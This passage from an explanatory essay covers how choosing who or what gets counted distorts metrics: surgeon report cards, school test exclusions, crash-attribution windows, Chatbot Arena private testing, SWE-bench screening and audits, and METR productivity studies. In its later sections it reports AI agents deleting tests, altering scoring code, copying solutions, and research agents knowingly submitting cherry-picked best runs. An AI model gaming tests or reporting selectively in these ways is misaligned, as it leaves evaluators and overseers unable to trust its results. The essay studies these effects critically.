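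Holding the mix of requests fixed would remove this effect, but it could also hide real progress. People who have learned that a chatbot can't do something may not ask a new version to do it, even if the new version can. *When Both Sides Adapt* notes that an experiment may reveal such an improvement only after users change what they ask for.

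## Schools, hospitals and carmakers that change who is counted

Many institutions can decide whom their scores include, whereas the users in the previous section left by their own choice. A surgeon can decline to operate, a school can send a pupil home on the day of a test, and a carmaker can choose which crashes to attribute to its software. Institutions can often also predict who will lower their score. Economists and doctors have studied such choices for decades. Their evidence is in one way better than the evidence on AI systems, because hospital and school records often include the people left out of the metric.

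### Surgeons who choose their patients

In December 1990, New York State began publishing each hospital's death rate for coronary bypass surgery, which reroutes blood around a blocked heart artery. It added the rates of individual surgeons in 1992, and Pennsylvania began publishing both that November. Supporters expected these report cards to guide patients to good surgeons and push bad ones to improve, but a surgeon can also lower a death rate by operating on healthier people. In a survey published in 1996, 63% of cardiac surgeons said the report cards had led them to accept only healthier candidates.

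Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used treatment records in *Is More Information Better?* because surgeons who dislike report cards might exaggerate in a survey. Data on bypass patients alone leave out the patients surgeons refuse, so the researchers also tracked older patients who entered hospital with a heart attack between 1987 and 1994, about 13% of whom had a bypass within a year. Hospitals have little control over who arrives with a heart attack because it is an emergency.

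They judged how ill patients were before treatment by the cost and length of their hospital stays in the previous year. They then compared the changes in New York and Pennsylvania with the changes in other states. The table shows the estimated effects of the report cards.

| | Bypass patients | All heart attack patients |
|---|---|---|
| Illness before treatment | 3.7 to 5.3% lower | No lower |
| Deaths within a year | About 1 percentage point lower | 0.45 points higher, but possibly by chance |

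Dranove and colleagues conclude that the death rate fell because surgeons were operating on healthier people. The first column alone could be mistaken for evidence that surgery had become safer.

The average bypass patient was healthier mostly because surgeons operated on more of the healthier patients, not necessarily because they turned many sick patients away. In the three-part split, the composition effect came more from entrants than leavers. In the main comparison, heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before were about as likely to get a bypass as they would have been without report cards. When the researchers compared New York and Pennsylvania only with three neighbouring states, they found that the bypass rate among the sicker patients was about one percentage point lower.

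The report cards seem to have harmed the sicker patients anyway. Their rate of returning to hospital with heart failure rose by about 2.1 percentage points, while the rate among healthier patients fell slightly. The sicker patients' rate of angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery from inside with a balloon, also fell by 1.5 to 1.7 points. That drop is too small to explain the whole increase in returns to hospital, even if each missing angioplasty would have prevented one. Dranove and colleagues suggest that delays in treatment and other changes they could not observe explain the rest.

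Peterson, DeLong and colleagues (1998) reached a more favourable conclusion about New York in *The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling*. They found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% among older New Yorkers between 1987 and 1992, against 19% nationwide. The share of patients who went to other states for the operation fell from 12.5% to 11.3%, whereas it might have risen if New York's surgeons had been refusing patients. The recorded risk of bypass patients in New York was also rising.

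Dranove and colleagues found a similar fall in deaths when they looked only at bypass patients, so the two teams disagree mainly about why deaths fell. Timing may explain part of the disagreement, since Peterson and colleagues' data end in the year that New York first published individual surgeons' death rates.

### Risk adjustment and what it misses

The usual defence against this kind of selection is risk adjustment, which compares a hospital's deaths with the number to expect from patients as ill as its own. New York collects information on about 40 conditions, such as diabetes and kidney failure, for every bypass patient. A statistical model then predicts each patient's chance of dying in hospital. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, follow the same approach and calculate

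risk-adjusted rate = (actual death rate / predicted death rate) × state average

Suppose the state average is 2.5%. A hospital that loses 4% of its patients when the model predicts 5% gets an adjusted rate of 2%. A hospital that loses 2% when the model predicts 1.5% gets 3.3%. The first hospital has twice as many deaths per patient but a better (lower) adjusted rate.

With this formula, a surgeon gains nothing on average by refusing a patient just because the patient's recorded risk is high. But refusing patients who are sicker than their records suggest still lowers the surgeon's expected adjusted rate. For example, the model might give two kinds of patient the same 5% risk, while a surgeon who examines them can tell that one kind has a 2% risk and the other 8%. A surgeon who treats equal numbers of both has an expected adjusted rate of 2.5%, the state average, while one who accepts only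 the first kind has an expected adjusted rate of 1%.

Dranove and colleagues give two further reasons why surgeons might avoid sick patients. Weak surgeons may do almost as well as strong ones on easy cases, so they can hide the difference by taking only those. Even if the risk adjustment is right on average, a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals help it less. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that publication itself affects these decisions. Surgeons in New York said they would be less likely to perform a risky bypass than an equally risky repair of a torn aorta, for which the state did not publish results.

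Cutler and colleagues examined whether hospitals began refusing risky patients after New York publicly identified them as having high death rates. Between 1991 and 1999, such a hospital lost about five bypass patients a month, or roughly 10% of its cases, in the first year after the announcement. The losses were all among patients with below-average risk, perhaps because healthier people had more time to choose another hospital. If the hospitals had started refusing risky cases, the losses should have been among the sickest patients.

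These hospitals' risk-adjusted death rates also fell, by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.8%. Losing healthier patients would tend to raise a hospital's raw death rate, so this doesn't look like a composition effect. But chance may explain some of the fall, since a hospital is most likely to get a bad rating after an unusually bad year. The study also compares hospitals within one state, so it would not detect a change if surgeons throughout New York had become equally reluctant to treat sick patients.

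Some of the improvement in New York may have come from removing surgeons. According to MDedge, a medical news outlet, 20% of the surgeons in the worst-performing quarter stopped doing bypasses after the report card came out, compared with 5% of the others. If the group is made up of surgeons, the resulting rise in its average is a composition effect, but patients still benefit if they go to a better surgeon instead. Whether a removal is harmful therefore depends partly on whom the metric is meant to serve.

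Research on public reporting in general mostly finds positive effects on patients, but Kelham, Wragg and Jones (2019) warn in *Public reporting of PCI operator outcomes* that results vary too much between studies for a confident conclusion.

### Leaving the sickest patients out of the count

New York also publishes death rates for angioplasty. Some heart attack patients go into cardiogenic shock, in which the heart can't pump enough blood to supply the body. Many die even with good treatment, so doctors who worried about their ratings had a reason not to treat them. To remove that reason, the state stopped counting these patients in 2006 as a trial and made the change permanent in 2008.

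*Rates of Invasive Management of Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (Bangalore, Guo and colleagues, 2016) compared similar shock patients in New York and in Michigan, which did not publish results. The table shows the share who had an angioplasty.

| | 2002–2005 | 2006–2007 | 2008–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York | 31.1% | 39.8% | 40.7% |
| Michigan | 41.2% | 52.6% | 57.8% |

Under the new rule, the rate in New York rose by almost ten percentage points. It rose even more in Michigan, where the rules had not changed, and the gap between the states grew from 10 points to 17, so New York's increase alone does not show that the rule worked.

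Healio's *Change in public reporting standards may lead to greater use of PCI* (2016) describes a study with a more encouraging result. After adjusting for differences between patients, the study found that angioplasty use among shock patients rose by 28% in New York and 9% in a group of comparison states. The benefit of the exclusion therefore depends on which states New York is compared with. Both studies found that New York's doctors still treated fewer of these patients than doctors elsewhere. *Contemporary Management of ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction-Related Cardiogenic Shock in New York* (2025) still called the reasons for such differences speculative.

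The exclusion satisfies the check from the first section, because a shock patient who survives isn't counted either. But it could encourage hospitals to record borderline cases as shock. It also makes the metric cover fewer patients, and may remove those whose outcomes reveal most about hospital quality. Dranove and colleagues think good and bad hospitals probably differ most in how well they treat the very sick.

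One proposal is to publish results for everyone with a given illness, whether or not they had an operation. A surgeon who refused a heart attack patient would then still share responsibility for what happened to that patient. California and Wisconsin published results by illness, and Dranove and colleagues found no robust evidence that doctors there changed whom they operated on. This is only weak support for the proposal, because both states relied on cruder hospital records and the researchers doubted that these reports had much influence on doctors at all.

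### Pupils who miss the test

In the late 1990s, Florida began judging schools by their pupils' results on a new state exam. A school could keep its weakest pupils out of its average by suspending them for bad behaviour when the exam was held.

The economist David Figlio used what Education Week (2005) called an unusual data set, covering every suspension in two large Florida counties over four school years, from 1996–97 to 1999–2000. Because weak pupils might misbehave more than strong ones, he compared pupils whom a school had suspended for the same incident, such as two who had fought each other, and checked whether those with low test scores received the same punishment as those with high scores.

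Schools punished weaker pupils more harshly than stronger ones all year, but the difference grew around the time of the exam, and only in the year groups that took it. This makes other explanations less likely. If teachers had only wanted calm during exams, they would have had no reason to keep weaker pupils away for longer than stronger ones.

Pupils who missed the exam could already take it on a later date, which was a partial safeguard. But a long enough suspension covers that date too (University of Florida, *Schools suspend poor students to raise test scores, study shows*, 2006).

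The study shows that schools responded to the incentive, but the suspensions may not have raised their averages much. In a school with 100 test-takers, if one pupil who would have scored 20 points below the mean misses the test, the mean rises by only 0.2 points. A gain that small matters mainly to a school just below a cutoff.

Later federal laws set minimum participation rates. The No Child Left Behind Act, which took effect in 2002, required schools to test at least 95% of their pupils and 95% of each sufficiently large group, such as pupils from poor families. A school that fell short missed its annual target, whatever its scores. Under the law that replaced it in 2015, a school's pass rate is the number of pupils who reach the required standard divided by at least 95% of all pupils, even if fewer took the test.

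Suppose 70 of a school's 100 pupils would pass. If 20 of the other 30 stay at home, the pass rate among test-takers rises from 70% to 87.5%. Under the 2015 rule, the school must divide by 95 instead of 80, so its rate is 73.7%. The school can still gain 3.7 percentage points by keeping five weak pupils at home, but further absences gain it nothing. The rule allows these five absences because some pupils will always be ill on test day, but it does not distinguish ill pupils from those the school wanted absent.

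### Pupils moved into exempt categories

A school can also leave a weak pupil out of its results by classifying the pupil as disabled. Many testing systems exempted pupils with disabilities, and schools have some discretion over who counts as disabled. Figlio and another economist, Lawrence Getzler, followed pupils in several Florida counties before and after the state introduced its exam. They found that schools became more likely to classify low-income and low-scoring pupils as disabled. The change was concentrated in schools with many low-income pupils, which were most at risk of a failing grade.

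Texas allows a more detailed test, because under its rules one can predict which pupils a school would gain most by exempting. In the 1990s, a school's rating depended on its overall pass rate and on the pass rates of its poor pupils and of each large ethnic group, so one weak group could hold down the whole school's rating. Suppose a school needs 50% of every group to pass, but only 18 of the 40 pupils in one group (45%) would. If the school exempts four who would fail, the rate becomes 18 out of 36, or 50%. Exempting four pupils from a group already well above 50% would not improve the school's rating.

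Cullen and Reback (2006), in *Tinkering Toward Accolades*, predicted which groups' exemptions would help a school's rating. They compared these predictions with changes in exemption rates across groups within the same school, across schools, and across versions of the rules, and found a "moderate degree of strategic behavior". A general rise in disability diagnoses can't easily explain the result, because they tested whether exemptions went to the groups that would help the rating.

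One countermeasure is a cap, such as the 2015 federal law's rule that a state may give no more than 1% of its pupils the alternative test for those with the most severe cognitive disabilities. Officials can enforce the cap without judging individual diagnoses, but a state may have more such pupils than it allows, and many states have asked for waivers. Cullen and Reback describe a conflict between allowing for differences among pupils and preventing manipulation. An exemption protects pupils for whom the test is unsuitable, and schools that teach many of them, but someone has to decide who qualifies.

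### Better scans and cancer survival

Relabelling can improve a metric even when everyone labels correctly and nobody is trying to raise a score. Doctors assign cancer patients to stages by how far the disease has spread. Feinstein, Sosin and Wells, whose 1985 paper named the Will Rogers phenomenon, compared lung cancer patients treated in 1977 with patients treated at the same hospitals between 1953 and 1964. In every stage, the later patients were more likely to survive six months, which made it look as though treatment had improved.

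But the later patients also had newer scans, which revealed small tumours elsewhere in the body that doctors would previously have missed. Doctors classified patients with these tumours as late-stage instead of early-stage. They were sicker than the other early-stage patients but healthier than most late-stage patients, so survival rose in both stages.

This relabelling also passes the check from the first section, because a patient's stage depended on the scan and not on how long the patient survived. Although the check tests whether a label is fair to the people who receive it, it doesn't detect whether the label's meaning changed between 1960 and 1977.

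Pooling all the stages removes the effect of relabelling, but the 1977 patients still did better. Feinstein and colleagues traced this to earlier diagnosis. If a scan finds a cancer two months sooner, the six-month survival period also starts two months sooner, so more patients are alive at the end of it even if each dies on the same day as before. The researchers therefore sorted both sets of patients by their symptoms, which new scans do not change. Survival was then similar in the two periods.

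### Crashes just after the software switches off

Time limits also affect crash statistics for cars with driver-assistance software. Systems such as Tesla's Autopilot steer the car and control its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when needed. Autopilot switches off if the driver brakes or turns the wheel firmly, and drivers often do both just before a crash. In 2022, US investigators described 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road-maintenance vehicles. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than a second before impact.

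If a company counted a crash as assisted only if the software was on at impact, it would classify many assisted crashes as manual. Each of these would lower the assisted total and raise the manual one. Suppose people drive ten million miles with the software and ten million without it, and ten crashes occur in each case. If the software switches off just before five of its ten crashes, the company would count 5 assisted crashes and 15 manual ones. Assisted driving would then appear three times as safe as manual driving, although the crash rates were the same.

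The usual remedy is to count a car's driving software as on if it was active shortly before the crash. Tesla's published safety statistics use a five-second window, while the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses 30 seconds in its crash-reporting order, first issued in 2021. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since June 2025, also covers crashes in which someone tried to switch the software on during those 30 seconds, even if the attempt failed. An earlier amendment had already revised the definition of "engaged" (Walters and Watkins, 2023, *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Reporting ADS- and ADAS-Involved Crashes*).

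At 60 miles an hour, a car travels about 440 feet in five seconds and half a mile in 30. To keep a crash out of the regulator's 30-second window by switching off, the software would have to detect the danger half a mile ahead, which is rarely possible. A five-second window catches a typical last-second handover, but it could miss a crash in which the software left the driver in a difficult situation ten seconds earlier. The 30-second window includes some crashes that had nothing to do with the software. That does little harm when the regulator is looking for cases to investigate, but it would make assisted driving look too dangerous in a comparison of crash rates.

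Under the 2025 version of NHTSA's crash-reporting order, a crash whose only serious consequence is that a vehicle needs towing counts if the car was driving itself, but no longer counts if it had only driver assistance. The number of reported driver-assistance crashes could therefore fall without any change in safety. NHTSA says some companies had also reported driver-assistance systems as self-driving ones, and vice versa. Companies have to report only the crashes they learn about, so those whose cars automatically transmit crash data will probably report more crashes than those whose cars don't.

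This evidence does not show that any carmaker designed its software to switch off to improve its statistics. Handing control back to a driver who brakes is sensible, and it has the same effect on the count whatever the carmaker intended.

### What depends on human motives

A surgeon who refuses patients, a school that suspends pupils and an AI agent that deletes tests all influence who or what is counted, and have some idea of which cases will score badly. Any optimizer with that influence and knowledge can raise an average by excluding the likely low scorers.

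The size of the effect is much harder to generalize from people to machines. Some of the surgeons' caution came from fear for their reputations. An algorithm that maximizes its expected score has no such fear, so it would gain nothing by avoiding a risky patient if the risk adjustment were accurate. It could still raise its score by avoiding patients who were sicker than their records suggested, and it might be better than a surgeon at identifying them.

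People also have reasons not to manipulate who is counted. Most surgeons want to help sick patients, and most head teachers would be ashamed to suspend a child over a test score. This may partly explain why Cullen and Reback found only moderate manipulation in Texas, although the exemption rules left room for more. Carmakers that fail to report crashes risk fines of up to $27,874 a day for each violation, which deters only an organisation that cares about losing money. An optimizer that values only its score has none of these restraints unless its designers build them in, so the moderate effects in schools and hospitals are a poor guide to how much it would manipulate its group.

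## Survivorship in benchmarks, leaderboards and studies of AI

People who measure AI systems also choose what to count. A company may test twenty versions of a model and publish the score of only one. Benchmark designers may drop tasks that look unfair, and programmers in a study may keep some of their work out of it. Readers then see only the models, tasks or people that remain. This distortion is survivorship, and it can occur even if everyone is honest and every published number is correct.

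### The best of ten equally good models

Suppose a company has ten equally good versions of a chatbot. Their benchmark scores will still differ by chance, because a benchmark relies on a limited number of questions or votes. If this noise is independent and normally distributed, the best of the ten scores will on average be about 1.54 standard deviations above the true level.

To derive this, measure each score by how many standard deviations it lies above the true level, and write Φ(x) for the chance that one score falls below x. The best score is below x only if all ten are, which has probability Φ(x)¹⁰. For x = 1 this is about 18%, so the best of ten beats the true level by more than one standard deviation 82% of the time. The average of the best score is

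∫ x · 10 φ(x) Φ(x)⁹ dx ≈ 1.54

where φ(x) is the height of the bell curve at x. The factor of 10 is there because any of the ten versions can be the best, and Φ(x)⁹ is the chance that the other nine score lower.

| Equally good versions tested | Average lead of the best over the true level, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
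| 50 | 2.25 |

The first few extra versions raise the best score the most. If the scores of equally good versions have a standard deviation of 10 points, a company that tests ten and publishes the best gains about 15 points on average without improving the model.

When the versions really differ, part of the winner's lead is real. If their true scores also follow a bell curve, the real share of the lead is the variance of the true scores divided by the sum of that variance and the variance of the noise. Suppose the standard deviation is 20 points for the true scores and 10 for the noise. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of 22.4, and the best of ten versions leads the average by about 34 points. Four-fifths of that lead, about 28 points, is real, and the rest, about 7 points, is luck.

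### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses, allowing for the strength of its opponents. A model should win about 64% of its contests against a model 100 points below it, and about 51% against one 10 points below it.

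In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined records of two million of these contests and 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. They found that some companies tested many unreleased versions of their models at once under anonymous names and published only the score of the version they preferred. Meta had 27 such versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting a separate leaderboard for images. Google had ten between January and March 2025, and academic laboratories had none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

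"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes two tests of how much a developer gains by submitting several versions of a model and keeping the best score. In the first, researchers submitted the same Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other companies' models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points either way. If those margins are 95% intervals, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more by chance over a quarter of the time. In the second test, researchers submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1097 and 1059. Chance is a less likely explanation for that 38-point gap, so the second test probably identified a better version.

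The dispute that followed was mainly about how much luck contributes. Singh and colleagues reported the result of their simulation inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in a summary and about 50 points from 20 versions in the main text. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points from testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, which fits the table above if the noise has a standard deviation of about 5 points.

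The operators' technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds the fair objection that the simulation mixes lucky scores with real differences between versions, and that helping a company find its best version is part of a benchmark's job. The note also points out that the effect of luck shrinks as new votes come in. If a model starts with 11 lucky points from 3,000 votes and then collects 3,000 more, its score over all 6,000 will be about 5.5 points too high. If the site counts only the new votes, the lucky points disappear.

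A company that can test 27 versions will usually find a better one than an equally skilled company that tests one, and new votes don't remove that advantage. The version that Arena's voters like best may not be the best for other purposes, or even the one the company releases. Meta's entry for Llama 4 was customised to appeal to human voters, and in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the public version to the site.

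The rules have since changed, mostly in ways that address lucky scores. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena (the site's current name) began marking a score as "preliminary" in September 2025 if the company had tested the model anonymously before release. The mark stays until enough new votes arrive. Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still lets companies test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Once a public model's test begins, however, nobody can stop it, and Arena publishes the result.

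Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting how many versions a company can test at once, for example to three. Publishing every score would let readers see whether a winner came from one attempt or 27, which they can't see under the current policy. The unpublished versions also fail the check from the first section, because a company would have published any of them that had come top.

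The researchers also found that Arena had stopped or almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing weak models doesn't automatically raise the scores of the rest, as it would raise a group's average, because the Bradley-Terry method accounts for opponents' strength. But the method needs enough contests to connect all the models, and removals can break those connections. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models.

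### How SWE-bench became SWE-bench Verified

Besides removing models, benchmark designers remove tasks. SWE-bench, the source of SWE-bench Verified, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects and hides the tests from the model. Some of its tasks were impossible or nearly impossible. The tests for one task required a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had chosen in a discussion the model could not read.

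OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers screened 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three of them reviewed each task, and a serious objection from any one was enough to remove it. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. Many tasks had both faults, and the screening removed 68.3% in total. OpenAI then chose 500 of the remaining tasks for the new benchmark.

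OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. The model had not changed, so the whole increase is a composition effect. The increase could still be a correction if the many unfair tasks in the original benchmark had made the old score too low.

OpenAI tested this by sorting tasks by how long a developer would need to complete them. If the screening had merely replaced hard tasks with easy ones, success rates within each difficulty level would have stayed the same. They rose, most clearly in the two easiest levels, as they would if the screening had removed impossible tasks. But they would also have risen if the reviewers tended to remove tasks that were difficult in ways the time estimates missed.

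The screening removed long tasks more often than short ones. Of the 1,699 tasks, 377 (about 22%) would have taken an experienced developer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these as possible, and the final benchmark has 45. That is about 12% of the long tasks, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. This may be because long tasks are harder to specify fairly, but the benchmark now measures mostly short repairs.

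Some of the discarded tasks were also solvable. If GPT-4o's two scores hold for the tasks the developers reviewed, it had solved roughly 8% of those they removed. OpenAI acknowledged that the screening was probably too strict, but preferred losing some good tasks to keeping bad ones.

### Why OpenAI stopped using it

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 for two reasons. One was that its audit, described in the first section, had found many flawed tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the task description didn't mention. For example, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults that the project's developers had fixed at the same time.

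The other reason was that models had been trained on the answers. The tasks come from public projects, which many companies use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task to find out what they had memorized. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced both for one task when given only the task's ID.

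The two problems make each other worse. A model that remembers the original fix may know about a requirement that the description leaves out, so it can pass a test that another model's correct solution would fail. An unfair task then tests memory, so as models train on more public code, their scores can rise on the tasks that are the worst measures of their ability.

### Looking for mistakes only among the failures

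Using an audit of failures alone, like OpenAI's in 2026, to clean a benchmark raises the score even if every task it removes is truly flawed. Suppose a model can correctly solve 60% of the tasks of every kind in this benchmark:

| Kind of task | Tasks | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Sound tests | 80 | 48 |
| Tests so strict that they reject correct solutions | 10 | 0 |
| Tests so lax that they accept wrong solutions | 10 | 10 |
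| All | 100 | 58 |

An audit of only the 42 failures will find the ten tasks with overly strict tests, and removing them raises the score from 58% to 58/90, or 64.4%. The ten tasks with lax tests stay in because the model passed them. Auditing the passes too would remove all 20 flawed tasks and leave 48/80, the true score of 60%.

The original score of 58% was closer to the truth than the score after the one-sided audit, because the two kinds of flaw had almost cancelled out. An audit of failures removes only failed tasks, so it can never lower a pass rate. If checking every task is impractical, auditors can check a random sample, which will contain passes and failures in roughly the same proportions as the full set.

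Auditing only the tasks that one model failed can also change the ranking of models. Suppose two models each pass 60 of 100 tasks. Auditors check the first model's 40 failures and remove ten flawed tasks, four of which the second model passed. The first model now scores 60/90, or 66.7%, and the second scores 56/90, or 62.2%.

The 2024 screening was better in one respect, since the developers reviewed tasks whether or not models had solved them. But they had to answer two questions about each task: whether the description was too vague, and whether the tests would reject valid solutions. Both flaws lower scores. The developers could report tests that were too easy to pass only under other problems. A screening can therefore favor finding flaws that lower scores even if it selects tasks for review fairly.

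OpenAI's later audit of SWE-Bench Pro also looked for lax tests. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks, and engineers judged 249 of those broken, or 34.1% of the public tasks. A separate review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4%. OpenAI withdrew its earlier recommendation to use the benchmark. The audit may still have missed some lax tests, because the engineers saw only the tasks that the filter had flagged.

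The best score on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 27.4% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound tasks could score at most 72.6%, so the leading model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least 7.7% of the benchmark. Using the engineers' figure, the minimum is 14%. Lax tests may explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

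Auditors can find scores that are too high or too low by reading the records of what an agent did. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of both. Some agents scored too high because they had found the answers online or changed the scoring code. Faulty grading made other scores too low. On CORE-Bench, for example, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, overly strict grading lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 17%.

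### Failed runs and flawless runs that don't count

An evaluation can leave out some attempts even if it keeps every task. *Learning to Ideate for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) tests agents on machine-learning competitions, with three runs on each. It averages only the runs that produced a valid submission, and gives a zero only if all three failed. An agent that scores 0.9 once and fails twice gets 0.9, and beats an agent that scores 0.8 all three times. If failures counted as zero, the first agent would get 0.3. The evaluation also leaves out 15 difficult competitions because agents often can't produce a valid submission in time. The paper discloses both choices, but they hide how often agents fail to produce a valid submission, which is one of the main differences between a reliable agent and an unreliable one.

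Excluding tasks for technical reasons is often harmless. Epoch AI scores models on 484 of the 500 tasks in *SWE-bench Verified*, the ones it has validated on its own computers. A model that passes 400 of the 500 tasks (80%) would score between 79.3% and 82.6% on the 484, depending on how many of the 16 excluded tasks it passes.

Two of Arena's scores for AI agents left out the cases where nothing went wrong. One measured how quickly an agent recovered after a command-line error, and the other measured whether it fixed a mistake after a user corrected it. Suppose one agent makes 2 mistakes in 100 tasks and fixes one, while another makes 40 and fixes 32. The second agent scores higher, 80% to 50%, even though it leaves eight mistakes uncorrected and the first leaves only one. Arena changed both scores in September and October 2026 so that getting something right the first time now counts in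 an agent's favour.

### Programmers who won't work without AI

Survivorship can also lower a result. METR has run two studies of how AI tools affect experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they intended to do in their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one, then compared how long the tasks took.

The second study began in August 2025 with 57 programmers, ten of whom had taken part in the first, and covered more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these estimates:

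| | Change in time when AI was allowed | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| First study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second study, returning programmers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second study, new programmers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Programmers in the first study were slower with AI. The later estimates point to time savings, but both intervals include zero. Taken at face value, they suggest that the tools of late 2025 helped only modestly or perhaps not at all.

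METR thinks the real benefit of AI was probably larger than it measured. In its survey, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks from the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other programmers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

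Random assignment doesn't solve the problem, because the programmers withheld these tasks before METR could assign them. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI saves one hour on each of six tasks and six hours on each of the other four, so it would save 30 of the 100 hours. If the programmer holds back the four tasks where AI helps most, even a perfectly run experiment will measure a saving of only 6 of the remaining 60 hours, or 10%.

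Some tasks also dropped out of the data after random assignment. Programmers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were mostly slow ones, work without AI would look faster than it is, which would again make AI seem less useful.

METR's argument depends on programmers knowing which tasks AI would speed up. It has found their estimates of their own speed quite unreliable, so AI may not have saved much time on some of the tasks they withheld. Some programmers had also started choosing tasks that suit AI, which could make the measured benefit larger than it would be on the mix of tasks they used to do. Hours are also hard to record when someone works on another task while an agent runs. METR therefore calls its result a likely lower bound, and only very weak evidence about how much the benefit has grown.

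Hospital records in the heart surgery study showed what happened to patients who never had an operation, but METR has no such records for tasks that nobody submitted. It is considering giving every programmer a fixed task, so that they can't withhold any. It is also considering assigning each programmer to work either entirely with AI or entirely without it. Programmers would then have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but even more people might refuse to take part.

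### Research agents that choose their own evidence

AI agents now carry out whole research projects, so they can choose the benchmark, run the experiments and decide which results to report. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems that write complete papers, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. The researchers invented a task so that the systems could not have seen it in training. In this task, a program must work out a hidden rule for accepting or rejecting rows of coloured shapes.

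In one experiment, each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets on which to test its method. The datasets had meaningless names, but the system could see the best previous score on each, and these scores were higher on the easier datasets. The systems tended to choose datasets with high previous scores or the first few in the list. They did not favour the datasets on which their own methods did well. The preference for easy datasets may therefore be a crude habit rather than an attempt to make a method look good, but the resulting paper would mislead readers in either case.

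Luo and colleagues found no sign that the systems accessed test data while training their models. But both systems sometimes used only part of a dataset, or made up a new one, without mentioning it in their papers. Both also used test results to decide which experiments to report, favouring those that did well on the test set even if their earlier results were weak. This is the best-of-ten problem again. If ten methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, their scores on a 1,000-question test have a standard deviation of about 1.4 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average, assuming that their errors are independent.

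Such faults are hard to detect from a finished paper alone. When the researchers asked an AI model to identify them using only the paper, it was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. When it also had the systems' logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. The researchers want journals and conferences to require the logs and code.

In a more recent study, InnovationEval, agents selected results on their own initiative. Owen of the research group Epoch AI published the study in October 2026, and *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) summarises it. The agents ran many nearly identical training runs, submitted the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. Their transcripts show that they knew what they were doing. Once Owen removed the selection that the task did not allow, little of the claimed improvement was left.

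Choosing the best run separately for each dataset inflates a result more than choosing one run for all of them. Suppose an agent makes ten equally good runs on five datasets, with independent noise. If it reports the single run with the best average, that average will be about 0.69 standard deviations too high, because noise partly cancels out across datasets. If it picks the best run on each dataset, the average will be 1.54 standard deviations too high, because every score in it was selected for favorable noise.

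Picking the highest score can also mean picking a run that broke the rules. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents, found that rule-breaking was disproportionately common among the highest-scoring runs, and it advises checking runs before ranking them. Results varied so much between identical runs that distinguishing two agents that use the same model would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each agent.

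Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers in papers by AI agents against the agents' own files. About four in five of the numbers without proper support appeared in the files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Many of these may be careless errors that don't favour the agent. But they make selective reporting harder to detect, because a program that only searched the files for each reported number accepted 87 to 95% of the misattributed ones. A reader needs to know which run produced a number and how many other runs there were.

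### Reporting only the accepted papers

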